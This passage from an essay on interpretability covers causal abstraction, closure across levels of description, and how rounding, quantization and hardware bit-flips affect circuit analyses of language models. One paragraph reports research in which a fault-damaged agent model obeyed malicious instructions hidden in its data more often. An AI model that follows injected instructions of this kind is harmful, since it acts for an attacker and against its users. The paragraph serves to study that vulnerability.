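Another option is to restrict how complex the map or the algorithm can be. As Pythia learned the task, simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that the model, rather than the map, was doing more of the computation. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the tiny networks either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one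 more unit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a third restriction: a good explanation should predict what the system will do in situations that nobody used to find the map. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is complicated, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains much. For example, a child might be able to tell whether two pairs of faces and shapes are alike in being "same" or "different". If the child does this by checking each pair, the child should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down.

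This restriction has some experimental support. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with a different set, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. However, the maps for untrained models had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how new the inputs are.

Generalisation is the best of the three restrictions, because it directly tests whether the map has just memorised the right answers. It is less useful against the rotated adder, which gives the predicted answer for any three numbers. Researchers must also decide which new inputs matter, which depends on what they want to predict. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* adds that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's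 variables.

### Comparing networks and combining evidence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so they make variants of each model by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task. They measure how closely two networks resemble each other by how well a linear map converts one's activations into the other's. The equivalence score is close to 1 if a model's variants resemble the other model as often as they resemble the original, and 0 if they always resemble the original more.

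They tried this on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted its items. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score across the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

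This is good evidence that the method can detect real differences between algorithms, but it relies on linear maps and on knowing which parts are irrelevant. Sun and Toneva also define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail, so their method compares networks at that level without showing that the level is the right one.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to be more careful about what each kind of evidence supports. If researchers can read information from a network's activations, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Similarly, scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many visual areas of the brain, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will classify the object.

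Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does. Zebra finches stop singing normally as soon as researchers silence a certain brain region, but they recover after permanent damage to it. Suddenly silencing the region apparently disrupts other circuits that can produce song without it.

Finding out how several parts work together requires tests for which rival accounts predict different results. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. So either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

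Even a well-designed set of swaps tests an algorithm only where researchers make the swaps. In the networks that did modular addition, swapping the whole output of the MLP would have supported both the trigonometric identity and the integral, because the two accounts differ mainly in the steps inside the MLP.

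## When arithmetic and hardware beneath a neural network matter

Sutter and colleagues' proof about transformers assumes that the numbers inside the network are perfectly precise. Most circuit analyses assume this too, usually implicitly, by treating activations as real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. A computer gives each number a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Its chip represents those bits as voltages. One can therefore describe the same network as real-number mathematics, as finite-precision arithmetic or as a physical device. An analyst who stops at the mathematics assumes that the rounding and the hardware make no difference.

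### A formal test

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, offer a test of when finer detail makes no difference. They start with a detailed description of a system, X, and group its states into a coarser description, Z. The coarser level has closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

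Here I is mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides must be equal no matter how far ahead one predicts.

One example is a gas in a box with two connected chambers. Suppose the gas has only two molecules. At each step, a coin toss decides whether a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber.

- Grouping the states by how many molecules are on the left is closed. If there is one, the chance of two at the next step is 1/4, whichever molecule it is.
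- Grouping them by whether both molecules are on the left is not closed. After a "no", the chance of a "yes" is 1/4 if one molecule is on the left and 0 if neither is, and a run of past "no"s doesn't reveal which.

Rosas and colleagues compare a closed level to software. A script that sets c to a + b gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. They also prove that a closed level allows control as well as prediction, provided that X describes the system completely. They find another closed level in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron's next state depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern, so a short list of these matches is enough to predict the retrieval of a memory.

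Closure is a good reason to ignore what lies below a level, but it is a poor stopping rule because one system can have many closed levels. In the box, the first molecule's position is also closed, since it changes with probability 1/4 wherever the second molecule is. Grouping states by that position is neither coarser nor finer than grouping them by the count. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walk through a network of communities that has three closed levels, one inside another: the walker's exact location, its community, and the size of that community.

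The most detailed level is always closed, and so is the useless level that puts every state in a single group. Pure noise is also closed, because nothing predicts it. Rosas and colleagues deal with noise and duplicates by finding the simplest machine that can generate each level's behaviour and counting levels with the same machine as one. That still leaves a hierarchy of levels, which they call the system's functional architecture, rather than the single set of basic operations that Pylyshyn wanted. A closed level may also explain very little, as with the wiring diagram of the MOS 6502 processor.

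The test also gives only a pass or a fail, and Rosas and colleagues say it is hard to apply to data from large systems. Researchers have to change the rounding in a language model to find out whether it matters.

### How rounding breaks closure

The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), explains rounding with numbers that can keep only three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer has to store 1,250. Real computers keep more digits and work in binary, but the same thing happens. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10<sup>20</sup> are 16,384 apart, so adding 3.14 to 10<sup>20</sup> changes nothing:

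(10<sup>20</sup> + 3.14) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

3.14 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 3.14

In real-number mathematics, these are the same sum. A description that treats them as the same is not closed, because predicting the computed answer requires knowing the order of the operations. A unit in a large network may add thousands of products, which can be done in a great many orders. But the errors are usually far smaller than in this example, and an analyst who follows proportionality can ignore them unless they change the result that needs explaining.

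### Linear networks that were not linear

A network without activation functions is linear, so in theory, adding layers does not let it compute anything new. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a deep linear network that used rounding as its activation function. The smallest ordinary positive number in the 32-bit format, m, is about 1.2 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Some software replaces any number closer to 0 than m with 0. The sum 2.5m − 1.6m + m should be 1.9m. If the computer starts with 2.5m − 1.6m, it gets 0.9m, rounds that to 0, and ends with m. If it starts with −1.6m + m, it gets −0.6m, rounds that to 0, and ends with 2.5m.

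Jakob Foerster built a network with three layers of weights to recognise handwritten digits, and scaled its activations down to about this size. The usual training method applies calculus to the equations as written, so it cannot take the rounding into account. Foerster instead used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score better. The network recognised 96.7% of new digits, compared with 92% for the same linear network trained in the usual way. Both the training method and the scale changed, but the usual method is already good at finding linear solutions, so rounding is the more likely explanation for the improvement.

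Anyone who analysed this network from its equations would wrongly conclude that it was linear. As in Thompson's evolved circuit, a blind search exploited something that the diagram left out. The diagram is much easier to correct here because it needs only one more rule, that numbers smaller than m become 0, and this rule is the same on every machine with the same settings. Ordinary networks also have little opportunity to exploit this rounding, since their activations are nowhere near 10<sup>−38</sup>.

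### Why some directions are special

Rounding may also affect how ordinary transformers store information. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few positions in a token's list of numbers hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. This is surprising because researchers can describe the residual stream along different axes without changing what the model computes, as long as they adjust the weights to match, so in theory no position should be special. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that finite precision might be the cause. Adding large numbers to small ones loses digits, so a model might work better if it keeps them in separate positions.

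In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this idea on a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. Each token's list had 1,280 positions, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes held extreme values. They first removed a small step in the model that depended on the choice of axes, and the extreme values remained. They then randomly rotated the trained model's axes, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but changes all the rounding. The model's predictions got very slightly worse, by much less than they vary between models trained from different random starting points.

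Rounding could still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose layers calculated along one set of axes while the residual stream used another. It learned as well as the original, and the extreme values appeared along the axes used for calculating but disappeared from the residual stream. A second model, with a different rotation every time a layer read from or wrote to the stream, also learned as well and had hardly any extreme values.

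Elhage and colleagues concluded that precision was not the main cause of the special directions. They suspected Adam, a popular training procedure. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately, so it favours the axes along which the computer happens to store the weights. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this suspicion by showing that a model with 12 million parameters had no special directions when trained with a simpler procedure instead of Adam. To explain the special directions, researchers had to look at how the network was trained rather than at a lower level.

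### One prompt, eighty answers

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. Users can often turn the randomness off by setting the "temperature" to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often gets different answers.

Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

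The usual explanation was that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines found that running a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first, and that repeating the same calculation gives exactly the same bits. But the number of users' requests the server handles together varies, and the software divides up its sums differently for different numbers of requests, so the rounding depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines replaced the software with a version that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version took 42 seconds for a job that had taken 26.

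The scores for "Queens" and "New" must have been almost equal for such small errors to matter. A circuit analysis could correctly explain why the model places Feynman's birth in New York but still fail to predict its wording. That prediction would require information about the other users' requests, which no amount of detail about the network itself would supply. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a single different word can lead to a different answer.

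Rounding can also affect the outcome of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and the software that generates the answers may round differently from the software that updates the weights. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, this mismatch made training collapse partway through unless the researchers corrected for it. When both programs produced bit-for-bit identical results, training went smoothly without a correction.

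### Rounding the weights

Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. If the largest weight in a group is 1, simple rounding to 8 bits turns a weight of 0.4 into about 0.402, and rounding to 4 bits turns it into about 0.429. This produces a slightly different network, which researchers could analyse separately, but quantizing is also a useful way to find out how much an existing analysis depends on digits it ignores.

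Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied this test to sparse autoencoders. Duan ran two models on the same text before and after rounding their weights, and used the same autoencoder to read the activations each time. A latent "survived" if its activations before and after rounding correlated above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

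| Bits per weight | Latents surviving in Pythia-70M | Latents surviving in Gemma 2 2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the original model even though almost a fifth of its latents had not survived, so measuring only its performance would not have revealed the change.

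The survival rates depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, 80% of Pythia's latents survive at 6 bits instead of 62%. None of Gemma's latents fell below 0.5 at 6 bits, so most of the damage was blurring. The latents that never became very active were the most vulnerable. Deleting small weights damaged mostly the same ones, which suggests that they are fragile in general, not just sensitive to rounding. Duan did not test whether the blurred latents changed what the models did.

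Larger parts of a circuit seem to hold up better. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts after its weights are rounded. With 4 bits per weight, the model got some facts wrong that it had previously got right. But it still relied on the same layers and the same token, the last in the subject's name, and the right answer usually remained among its top few choices. Copying the original model's activations into the 4-bit model at that token did much to restore the right answer. With 2 bits, the model recalled nothing correctly, and copying activations at that token didn't help. Zhou and colleagues conclude that 4-bit rounding adds noise to a working mechanism, while 2-bit rounding destroys it.

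Zhou and colleagues used a larger model and a more careful rounding method than Duan, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, it makes sense that a circuit described in terms of layers and tokens would survive changes that blur most of the latents. An analyst who chooses finer primitives may therefore need to consider the arithmetic more closely.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested whether rounding harms models by rearranging their circuits. If it did, the tasks whose circuits changed most should lose the most accuracy. In nine models on 22 tasks, they measured how far 4-bit rounding changed the pattern of activity across attention heads. The correlation between this change and the loss of accuracy was 0.38, but it fell to 0.05 once they allowed for differences between models and between kinds of task. The damage was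 mostly spread out. On average, they had to restore about half of a model's layers to 8 bits to recover 75% of the lost accuracy. With every layer at 8 bits, the models did about as well as the originals.

### When the hardware fails

Rounding follows fixed rules, but chips can also produce errors when radiation, unstable voltage or ageing flips a stored bit. One flipped bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how such abnormal values can spread through a model's attention and MLP layers.

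In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two random bits in one random weight of a language model, then had it carry out tasks with tools. They repeated this more than 4,300 times with different faults. In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, accuracy on smart-home tasks fell only from 75.6% to 71.4% on average. Many failures were obvious, such as the model repeating one token until it reached its limit. A few faults left the model fluent but made its actions wrong.

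One of these faults had caused the model to obey malicious instructions hidden in its data, so Rubey and colleagues tested that damaged copy further. Such attacks succeeded 43% of the time, up from 31% without the fault, while the copy did its ordinary tasks about as well as before. This shows that one wrong weight among 27 billion can make a model more vulnerable to these attacks, although the researchers had selected this fault, and the success rate hardly changed across all the faults.

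Rubey and colleagues measured the model's behaviour, so their results don't show what the fault did to its circuits. Researchers could in principle find out by analysing the damaged copy, because a wrong weight can be analysed like any other. They would need physics only to explain how the weight became wrong. The practical danger is that they analyse an undamaged copy while people are using a damaged one.

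Some hardware faults corrupt calculations even when every stored weight is correct. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that certain chips used for training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance made errors only with particular data, and that chips that passed general stress tests could still fail in training. ByteDance's engineers found the faulty chips by replaying the exact calculations that had gone wrong. In these cases, predicting the result requires knowing which chip did the calculation, as well as the weights and the rules of arithmetic.

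Where a fault occurs affects how long it disrupts training. In *TrainSDC* (2026), faults in the calculations that determine which positions attention heads attend to did longer-lasting damage than faults in the MLPs or in what the heads copy, although the latter disturbed training more at first. In either case, training produces weights that researchers can analyse without knowing about the fault.

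### How often the lower levels matter

These studies suggest that arithmetic and hardware seldom change which parts belong to a circuit when a model runs normally, but none of them measured exactly how often by repeating a collection of published circuit analyses at several levels of precision. Changing all the rounding in Anthropic's model made almost no difference, and nearly all of Duan's latents survived at 8 bits. Rounding matters more when two tokens are almost tied, when weights have very few bits, or when somebody has trained a network to exploit it. In all of these cases, specifying the exact arithmetic completes the description, and only faulty chips require describing the hardware as well.

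Thompson's circuit was different because its normal operation depended on physical interactions that its gate diagram omitted. Brains may be like the circuit or like the networks. It is much harder to find out which, because researchers can't rerun a brain with the same connections but without its nitric oxide, as they can rerun a network with the same weights but different rounding.
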